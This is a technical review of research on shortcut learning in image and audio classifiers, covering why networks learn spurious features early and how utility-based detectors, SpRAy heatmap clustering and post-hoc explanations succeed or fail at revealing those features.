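Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, vary the complexity of the shortcut as well. Their inputs are also lists of +1s and −1s. One set of entries determines the core feature, which always equals the label. A separate set determines the spurious feature, which agrees with the label on a chosen share of examples. Both features are functions of the same type, and the number of entries each one uses, called its degree, controls how hard it is to learn.

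A parity function multiplies its entries together. Flipping the sign of any one entry reverses the answer, so a network that has found nine of ten relevant entries still can't predict the answer. A staircase function adds up products of increasing length, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and takes the sign of the total. A network can learn the short products first and build on them. Qiu and colleagues argue that this gradual progress is closer to learning on real data.

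They trained small two-layer networks on both types, with the features agreeing on 90% of examples. With parities of degree 4 and 10, the network learned the spurious feature fully before it made progress on the core one, and for a clear period its mistakes identified the conflicting examples. With staircases of degree 7 and 14, it learned parts of both features at the same time, although the spurious one was still simpler. A simpler shortcut therefore does not guarantee the phases that LfF, SPARE and Just Train Twice rely on.

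The spurious feature also delayed learning of the core feature, because it left less error to drive that learning. Suppose the network has learned the shortcut and gives probability α to the label it indicates, which is the best prediction the shortcut alone allows. The remaining error is 1 − α on an aligned example and α on a conflicting one. These examples occur with frequencies α and 1 − α, so each kind contributes α(1 − α) to the average error, for a total of 2α(1 − α). Without any correlation, the average error would be one half. The training signal for the core feature is therefore multiplied by 4α(1 − α), which is 0.36 at α = 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99.

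This delay helps utility-based detectors because it lengthens the period in which the network has learned the shortcut and little else. That period is shorter or absent when the network learns the shortcut late or the shortcut has a weaker correlation. Such a shortcut can still do harm, as Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one still slowed learning substantially. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature even at α = 0.99, but with a limited training set, slower learning led to worse final performance.

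They then tested whether Just Train Twice and SPARE could find the conflicting examples. Their main measure was the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples that are both flagged and conflicting, divided by the number that are flagged, conflicting or both. If 6,000 examples conflict and a method flags 6,000, 4,000 of them correctly, the score is 4,000/8,000, or 0.5.

Both methods did well on data resembling the parity case but badly on two harder datasets. One had 60,000 examples with staircases of degree 10 and 14, again with 90% aligned. The other, called hard domino, joined two photographs into one image. One photograph showed the cat or dog to be classified, and the other showed a truck or car that matched the label 95% of the time. The best Jaccard score on these datasets stayed below 0.5, whichever early epoch the methods used. Retraining with extra weight on the flagged examples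 did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on hard domino, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The low accuracies may partly reflect how hard the core features are to learn from so little data. The Jaccard scores are more direct evidence that the methods failed to identify the conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues conclude that popular benchmarks make these methods look better than they are, because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core ones. They count Waterbirds and the coloured digits among the easy cases.

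Complexity also depends on the network. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) generated points in a plane and varied how intricate the correct boundary between the classes was. Networks of a fixed size relied more on the shortcut as the boundary became more intricate, and larger networks relied on it less. When the classes overlapped, so that the core feature could no longer predict the label perfectly, larger networks instead relied on the shortcut more, at least when few examples broke the correlation. When the boundary was a straight line, networks trained in the ordinary way relied little on the shortcut until about 99% of the data carried the correlation. The study measured reliance rather than learning speed, but its results suggest that a detector tested with one network may behave differently with another on the same data.

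### Learning speed as an eigenvalue

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains differences in learning speed with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A training step on one example changes the network's weights, and therefore its output on other examples. The kernel is a table of how strongly each example affects the others. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes training predictable.

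For such a network with a squared-error loss, the kernel's eigenvectors split the training error into separate patterns across the examples. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, and the error along it shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower pattern still has 63% of its initial error when the faster pattern's error has fallen to 1%.

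Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network whose data form clusters. For example, two clusters might have centres that lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, with a variance of 0.1 around each centre. If the clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, the eigenvalues are 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05 and 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the network learns the direction of the big cluster seven times as fast. In a dataset like Waterbirds, the big clusters are birds on their usual backgrounds, so the directions the network learns fastest contain the shortcut.

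The imbalance remains after training. In the same example, the trained network gives the two directions weights of about 0.90 and 0.33, whereas both would be close to 1 if the variance were close to zero. However, faster learning doesn't always mean more influence on the final network. Moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight. Lim and colleagues point out that a large cluster near the origin may be learned slowly and still strongly affect the decision boundary.

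To apply this to real networks, they define a measure that they also call availability. Hermann and colleagues set availability when generating their data, whereas Lim and colleagues compute it from a network's kernel K and a candidate labelling g, a list of +1s and −1s:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

The score is high when the labelling lines up with the patterns that have large eigenvalues, which the network should learn quickly. Someone has to propose the labelling first, so the measure can be used to check a suspected shortcut but not to find an unknown one. Lim and colleagues found their labelling by inspecting how trained networks classified each group of test images.

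For a Waterbirds network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, the shortcut labelling separated waterbirds on water from all other images. Its availability exceeded that of the true labels by an average of 0.015 over five runs, with a spread of 0.045, so this result alone is weak evidence that the shortcut was more available. A small difference is unsurprising because the two labellings disagree only on the 56 waterbirds on land. The gap was clearer on a version of Colored MNIST, where it was 0.098 with a spread of 0.013.

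### Two shortcuts in Waterbirds

Lim and colleagues also report a case that their measure missed. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, which should have made the network more likely to rely on the background. They then considered labels based only on the background, so that every image with a water background counted as a waterbird. Early in training, the network learned these background labels more slowly than the true labels, and the background labels' availability was consistently lower. Yet the trained network's test predictions matched the background labels better than the true ones.

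The reason was that the network began with another shortcut, calling every image a landbird, because most of the training images show landbirds. It therefore appeared to quickly learn any labelling with many landbirds. In the original Waterbirds training set, calling everything a landbird agrees with the true labels on 76.8% of images, with the background on 74.1%, and with the "waterbird on water" labelling on 78.0%. The network did learn the "waterbird on water" labelling faster than the true one.

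A detector that relied on this network's early mistakes would have picked out the rarer class, as Just Train Twice tended to do on CelebA. With the original counts, it would have flagged all 1,113 waterbirds, of which only 56 (5%) conflict with the background shortcut. The proportion is the same in the whole training set, so the detector would have done no better than picking images at random. Giving both classes equal weight in training might remove the problem.

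The case is weaker evidence against the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn. The class imbalance gave the true labels a head start, and the network may not have learned anything about birds by that point. The background could still have been easier to learn than the bird's appearance. The mistake was to infer that a feature is harder to learn because its labelling came later.

Pretraining can reverse the order more genuinely. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. For a network trained from scratch, the colour-based labels had higher availability than the true ones in both the early and late phases of training, and the network relied on them. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true labels had higher availability throughout, and the network relied more on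 them. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that pretrained networks were more robust to spurious features of varying complexity.

### Where the ease assumption holds

These experiments support the assumption in some conditions and undermine it in others:

| Condition | What the network learns first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut much simpler than the core feature | The shortcut, even without an extreme correlation | LaBonte and Muthukumar; parities in Qiu and colleagues |
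| Shortcut somewhat stronger, very high correlation | The shortcut | Inequality of Fazla and Hashemi |
| Shortcut somewhat stronger, lower correlation | The core feature | The same inequality |
| Both features learnable in small steps | Parts of both together | Staircases in Qiu and colleagues |
| Pretraining on the core feature | The core feature | Cats and dogs in Lim and colleagues |
| Very unequal classes | The commoner class | Small birds in Lim and colleagues |

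The theoretical results describe wide or shallow networks on artificial data, so the boundaries between these conditions are uncertain for a modern image classifier. The table is also hard to use in practice, because placing a dataset in it requires knowing both the shortcut and the core feature, and people use detectors when they don't know the shortcut.

A shortcut can do harm even when it is not easier to learn than the core feature. When the network learned the two staircases together, the spurious one still hindered learning of the core one.

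## Spectral Relevance Analysis: finding shortcuts by clustering heatmaps

Explanation-based detectors examine the finished model, so they avoid the question of what a network learns first. Much of their appeal goes back to an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes this case and presents Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method for finding others like it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

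### The copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small visual details in several areas of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest.

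The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag from the same online collection. The test pictures had the tags too, and researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues followed up on the heatmap by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the car as a horse.

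### From one heatmap to a whole class

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. The share that a neuron receives is its relevance, R. If z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer, then

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

where k runs over all the neurons that feed into j. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons. They get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The pixels' relevances therefore add up to the output score. This alone does not make the map accurate, since a map that divided the score equally among all pixels would add up too.

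SpRAy computes such a map for every picture in a class and shrinks the maps to a common size, 20 × 20 in the main experiments. It then builds a similarity graph that links two maps if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of maps.

SpRAy then finds groups in this graph. Let W be a table with 1 for each linked pair and 0 for the rest, and D a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W (the experiments used a normalised version), and its number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if three maps that highlight a corner are all linked to each other, and the only other link joins two maps that highlight a horse, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the groups raises the second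 eigenvalue to about 0.08, still far below the third. Because groups in real data are seldom completely separate, SpRAy uses this jump between consecutive eigenvalues, called the eigengap, to identify them.

The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, called its spectral embedding. Closely linked maps get similar coordinates, and a standard clustering algorithm can then group them into clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method by plotting the embedding in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring points together. A person then looks at the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster and decides whether the model is using something it shouldn't.

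SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape ones. A single shortcut can therefore produce several clusters. Clustering the photographs or the neural network's heatmaps gave only one main group.

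Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from looking at individual heatmaps, so this was a test with a known answer. SpRAy also found a problem in the neural network that a manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed. It picked out a small cluster of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the preprocessing extended the pictures by copying their border pixels, which usually added smooth blue strips to pictures of aeroplanes in flight. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score considerably, and adding sky-blue strips to pictures of other things raised it.

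### Five parts of the explanation assumption

The assumption that an explanation will show the shortcut combines several requirements:

1. The map is faithful, meaning that it highlights what the model actually uses.
2. The shortcut feature separates from the core feature, either in the heatmap or in whichever layer of the network supplies the relevances.
3. The inspected examples contain the shortcut feature.
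4. Enough of them contain it to form a cluster.
5. A person recognises the feature and judges it irrelevant.

How faithfully a heatmap shows a network's strategy depends on the explanation technique. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks playing the video game Breakout, which learned to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall so the ball would bounce around behind it. As the networks learned this strategy, LRP gave the tunnel more and more relevance. Maps based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, gave the tunnel none.

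The tag was easy to separate from the horse because it sat in a corner. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, studied harder cases. They compared a model's attribution maps with those of two other models, one trained for the same task on roughly balanced data and one trained to recognise the suspected shortcut feature. On Waterbirds, the regions associated with the task were mostly in the middle, where the birds are, while those associated with the background were more spread out. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, both kinds of region were generally diffuse. On photographs of skin lesions, some shortcut regions were close to the task regions or overlapped them. This comparison requires a known attribute and group labels, so it cannot replace SpRAy for finding unknown shortcuts.

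SpRAy can also cluster relevances from inside the network. A hospital's colour tint covers the same pixels as the tissue, but different internal units may respond to the tint and to the cells. However, a person can't read these internal maps as pictures, and the user has to choose which layer to analyse.

The third and fourth requirements are in tension. If a fifth of the pictures had a tag, a random sample of ten heatmaps would include none from tagged pictures about 11% of the time. If only 1% had the tag, even a sample of 100 would include none 37% of the time. SpRAy removes this risk by processing the whole class, but then the rare pictures have to form a cluster. In a class of 500, only five pictures would have the tag. Each heatmap is linked to about six neighbours, so even if those five were most similar to each other, each would also be linked to at least two heatmaps outside the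 group.

As for the fifth requirement, anyone can see without training that a copyright tag is not part of a horse. It is harder to judge whether the size of an ovarian follicle is a legitimate sign of its maturity, which is one of the questions in the next experiment.

### Using SpRAy to label the groups

Besides revealing shortcuts, SpRAy's clusters could supply the group label that many correction methods need for each image. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using little data and very strong correlations.

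They used five datasets and built two versions of four of them, with 1,000 images in each version. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had that class's usual value of the shortcut feature. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed this way, and the other was split evenly. A group that went against the correlation therefore had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. The fifth dataset, Follicles, kept its 1,507 images and its natural correlation. The last column below gives the lowest and highest share of correct labels among the groups that SpRAy produced.

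| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut feature | Correct SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Symmetric 82–100%, asymmetric 98–100% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | Symmetric 20–99%, asymmetric unusable |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | Unusable in both versions |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue | Hospital's colour tint | Symmetric usable for one class only, asymmetric 65–100% |
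| Follicles | Layers of cells around the follicle | Size of the follicle | 63–97% |

On symmetric Squares, the labels identified 19 of the 20 conflicting images and wrongly flagged two others. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, they identified 13 of 20 and wrongly flagged 29. The Jaccard score, which Qiu and colleagues used for utility-based detectors, is 0.86 for Squares and 0.27 for CelebA Smiling.

The watermark result is surprising because a watermark resembles the copyright tag, and individual heatmaps clearly showed that the model used the watermark. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would probably have found this one within a few pictures. But while the copyright tag was either present or absent, every image had a watermark, with an opacity anywhere from 0 to 1, and Delzer and Bender divided the groups at 0.5. Sorting the images therefore meant finding a boundary on a continuous scale,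 with only ten images on the rarer side in each class.

In two other cases, SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the intended shortcut. In symmetric Camelyon17, it separated a few images in which a black bar covered part of the tissue. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample, but they had no background colour labels to check this. If the model used background colour, SpRAy found a real shortcut, and the result counts as a failure only because that shortcut was not the intended one.

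The CelebA Blond models also relied less on their shortcut, gender. Without correction, their worst-group accuracy was 38% and 41% in the two versions, compared with 2% on symmetric Squares. Gender may therefore have left a weaker pattern in the heatmaps.

Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced good groups, so Delzer and Bender drew clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots after trying many settings. The choice of layer mattered most. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and layers near the output usually worked best for the other datasets. How clear the heatmaps looked did not reliably predict cluster quality, since some clear ones on CelebA gave poor clusters and some poor ones on Squares gave excellent clusters. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced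 their labels.

### What the labelling errors cost

Delzer and Bender ran four correction methods with both sets of labels. One retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and another gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The other two estimate the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut feature. One then removes that direction, and the other penalises the network's sensitivity to it. The table shows the mean accuracy across the four groups, averaged over the four methods, for the five settings with usable SpRAy labels.

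| Setting | No correction | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.6% | 74.2% |

Correction raised accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points with true labels and 7.8 with SpRAy labels. These averages exclude the four settings in which SpRAy labels were too poor to use. The averages are also noisy. On asymmetric Squares, the SpRAy labels were almost perfect, but the method that removes the shortcut direction reached 76.2% accuracy with them and 85.2% with the true labels. Delzer and Bender mostly blame model selection, since two validation images per minority group are too few to identify the best version of a corrected model.

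Averages also obscure cases where correction with SpRAy labels lowered worst-group accuracy. On asymmetric Camelyon17, this accuracy was 42.1% before correction. All four methods raised it when given true group labels, to between 54.9% and 75.6%, but three of the four lowered it when given SpRAy labels, to between 32.2% and 38.6%. The most consistent method in the study needs no group labels, because it adds generated counterfactual images to the training data.

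### Describing explanations in words

The audio detector in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* worked much better, but on an easier problem. Four of the five planted correlations had become shortcuts, and the detector only had to name the sound behind each one, not label individual clips.

The pipeline divides a clip into 100-millisecond segments, masks different combinations of them and records the classifier's output. It then trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict that output from the pattern of masked segments. The pipeline keeps the tenth of the segments with the highest importance scores in the forest, silences the rest and uses six audio-language models to caption what remains. For each captioning model, a language model condenses the captions of 30 clips per class into five concepts, preferring those that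 recur within the class and are absent from the others. The pipeline keeps a concept if the captions from at least three of the six models support it.

The surviving concepts included "Laughter" for applause, "Male Speech" for cars and "Speaking" for liquids, all of which matched the planted sounds. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, the pipeline produced only "Continuous Sound". Only one of the six caption models had recognised the wind, so the vote discarded that more specific answer. None of these concepts appeared for classifiers trained without the planted sounds. The pipeline also did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that correlation.

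The paper reports no false alarms, but its scoring was lenient. For a classifier with no planted shortcut, the list of concepts passed if it included the target sound, whatever else it contained. The list for the clean applause classifier also contained "Crowd Noise", "Beep" and "Explosion". "Explosion" was a misdescription of applause, but crowd noise was really there, as 21 of the 30 explained clips had crowd-related annotations. It could be an unplanned shortcut or just a sound that occurs at the same time as applause. The experiment did not test which, so a person auditing the classifier would have to.

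The settings differ in how far they met the five requirements:

| Requirement | Horse pictures | Delzer and Bender's images | Audio clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | Confirmed by removing and adding the tag | Clear for the watermark, less certain elsewhere | Supported by masking the input and by lower recall without the planted sounds |
| Separation | Tag in a corner | Good for Squares, poor for gender and often for tint | Good for speech and laughter, less clear for wind |
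| Feature present | In about a fifth of horse pictures | In every image, with varying values | In every clip of the target class |
| Enough examples | Yes | Only ten in most conflicting groups | Yes |
| Human recognition | Easy | Researchers knew the intended shortcut | Scored against the known answer |

The audio correlation was perfect, because every clip of the target class contained the accompanying sound and no clip of the other classes did. Unlike utility-based detectors, the audio pipeline didn't need conflicting samples, since it looked for a recurring sound. Delzer and Bender needed SpRAy to pick out the few exceptions.

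Neither study properly tested the last requirement, because a proper test needs people who do not already know the shortcut. Someone who sees "Laughter" listed for an applause classifier may well become suspicious. "Continuous Sound" is a weaker clue, since the reader would have to listen to the clips, notice the wind and decide that it has nothing to do with birds.

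## Blinded tests: can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tests whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they do not already know about, which is when a detector would be most useful. In its motivating example, an engineer receives a model that diagnoses knee arthritis from X-rays and does not know that the model relies on a hospital's tag.

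### Models with a verified shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays in five age classes, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a signal in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not yet reached puberty. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as a non-visible one.

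The study used a spurious score to check that a model had picked up the signal. Among images that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the marked class, the score is the share that the model assigns to that class once the signal is added. If a model places 1,000 untagged X-rays in other age classes and adding the tag moves 900 of them to the pre-puberty class, its score is 0.9. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, and one with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal. This check keeps models that never use the planted signal out of the faulty group, but it also limits the comparison to clear cases, since a model with a score of 0.5 would belong to neither group.

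Computing the spurious score requires no explanation of the model. Anyone who already suspects the tag and can paste it onto images can directly test whether the model relies on it, so explanations matter most for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

### What the heatmaps showed

Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based attribution techniques. The first is the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

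They compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | A high value means | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The map shows the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
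| Unknown signal: faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | The map gives no warning | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal and faulty models' maps of a tagged image | A normal model looks faulty | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | A normal model looks faulty | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the image contained the tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted it, but the normal models' maps often did too. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched a map of the tag alone slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). On the knee X-rays, the two SmoothGrad scores were 0.48 and 0.49. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it, unless someone also edits the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

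The blur was harder to detect. Even when the image contained it, the known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. An appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Does the conclusion follow from the similarity scores?

For three of the four techniques, the maps of faulty and normal models differed on hand X-rays without a tag. Their unknown-signal scores were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, produced similar maps. Yet the paper concludes that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, which would suggest that the maps of faulty and normal models are similar.

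The false-alarm scores were mostly higher than the unknown-signal scores. They read this as a sign that the techniques are more likely to flag a normal model than to detect a faulty one. Even if the two models' maps differ, the difference may not help in practice, because the engineer has only one model and must notice something odd in its maps without a normal model to compare it with. An untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight, and a slightly unusual pattern over the bones would not lead her to suspect one.

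The tables also lack a comparison between two normal models, so the scores can't show whether the maps are informative. Networks that start from different random weights can produce different maps even when neither has a shortcut. If two normal models typically scored 0.37, the difference between faulty and normal models would not be evidence of a shortcut. If they typically scored 0.9, the maps would contain a clear sign of the fault, though users might not be able to recognize it.

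The unknown-signal measure combines two conditions that need not occur together: the engineer does not know about the tag, and none of her images contain it. Researchers who had not suspected the copyright tag saw it in a heatmap because many of their horse pictures contained it. An engineer with X-rays from the original hospital would be in a similar position. The known-signal scores would apply to her maps, although she would still have to rule out a false alarm. The pessimistic result applies most directly to people whose test images come from somewhere else.

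### Concepts and influential training images

Concept activation methods measure how sensitive a model is to a concept the user supplies. For TCAV, the version in the study, the user collects images containing the concept, such as X-rays with tags. A linear classifier learns to separate the model's internal activations for these images from its activations for other images, which gives a direction for the concept. TCAV then measures how a class's score changes along that direction.

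When the concepts included the planted signals, a significance test detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also supplied six clinical concepts, such as the wrist, based on regions a radiologist had annotated. With only these concepts, the test found no difference between faulty and normal models. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but it is unsurprising, because a score for the wrist does not measure sensitivity to a tag. TCAV seemed less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

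A related method, ACE, proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, so nobody has to think of the tag first. But its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The study's other type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the model's loss for a chosen test image. If the test image contained the planted signal, the top-ranked training images contained it more often when the model was faulty, even when the signal was the blur. But the user has to pick such a test image and then notice what the training images have in common. A standard quality measure for these rankings, the share of top images from the test image's own class, rose for faulty models, so someone relying on it could trust a faulty model more.

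### The 200-person study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The study randomly assigned them to a group that heard about possible spurious signals or one that did not. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

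| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. This is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion because it measures what people do with explanations rather than how similar two heatmaps look.

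The ratings are slightly more encouraging than "ineffective" suggests. Participants who didn't know about the shortcut gave the faulty model a 3 if they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV. They gave the normal model a 4, which was also the control group's rating for the faulty model. The paper marks these ratings as statistically significant. The explanations apparently made people less confident in the faulty model without convincing them that it was defective. A rating of 3 would probably not stop a deployment, but it might prompt another check. Influential training images did not help people distinguish the models, since the median rating was 3 throughout.

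Warning people also lowered the normal model's median rating, from 4 to 3, among those who saw TCAV and among those who saw only predictions. Some of the lower ratings for the faulty model may therefore reflect general suspicion.

### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, supply something close to the missing baseline. They replace the human with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it is faulty. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models, each from different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the test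 models are new to the classifier, it has to find a difference that recurs across faulty models rather than rely on random differences between individual networks.

The idea comes from information theory. The best possible classifier would have an average loss, in bits, of 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. This divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, so that the classifier can only guess, and 1 when they do not overlap. In practice the classifiers were often too inaccurate for their loss to give a good estimate of the divergence, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

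They first tried their score and Adebayo's measures on artificial explanations. An ideal set of heatmaps highlighted a planted stripe whenever the faulty model used it, and a useless set was random noise. The unknown-signal similarity was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. Their own score was 0.823 for the ideal maps and 0.512 for the noise.

Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between random images, but Cardozo and colleagues found almost perfect similarity between random heatmaps. One possible reason is that the SSIM formula contains small constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values. When heatmaps are faint, these constants can dominate the result and push it towards 1, whatever the maps show. A rule of thumb for "weak" similarity that works for one set of heatmaps may therefore not work for another.

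Cardozo and colleagues then tested real explanations, heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signal they planted was a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. The "no signal" columns below are for heatmaps of images without the planted signal, like the engineer's untagged X-rays.

| Dataset and signal | Heatmaps, all images | Heatmaps, marked class, no signal | Heatmaps, other classes, no signal | Influential training images, all | Extracted concepts, all |
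|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always identify a faulty model from a heatmap of an image that had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. Their result suggests that the differences in Adebayo's maps could have been systematic, although images of simple shapes are very different from X-rays.

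Unlike the engineer, however, the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled explanations of models with the same planted signal. To use it on a new X-ray model, someone would need faulty models with that model's shortcut, and so would already have to know the shortcut. Training the classifier on models that use a square and testing it on models that use a stripe would better match the engineer's situation. The experiments show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, which is compatible with Adebayo's finding that people fail to extract it.

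### When the shortcut is only in the training images

A heatmap of a test image cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show how this can mislead someone investigating an error. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images with sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often classified sheep as cows. They made a heatmap of one misclassified sheep with Grad-CAM, a common technique that uses a network's later layers. The heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep, although the network made the error because the red square was missing.

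Their own method looks for the cause in the training set. Let g_test be the gradient of the loss on the test image with respect to the network's weights, and g_train the same for a training image. The method scores each training image by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

S = (g_test · g_train) / (‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖)

A training step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers it on the test image if S is near 1, and raises it if S is negative. The method then calculates how S changes with each pixel of the training image, which gives a heatmap of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

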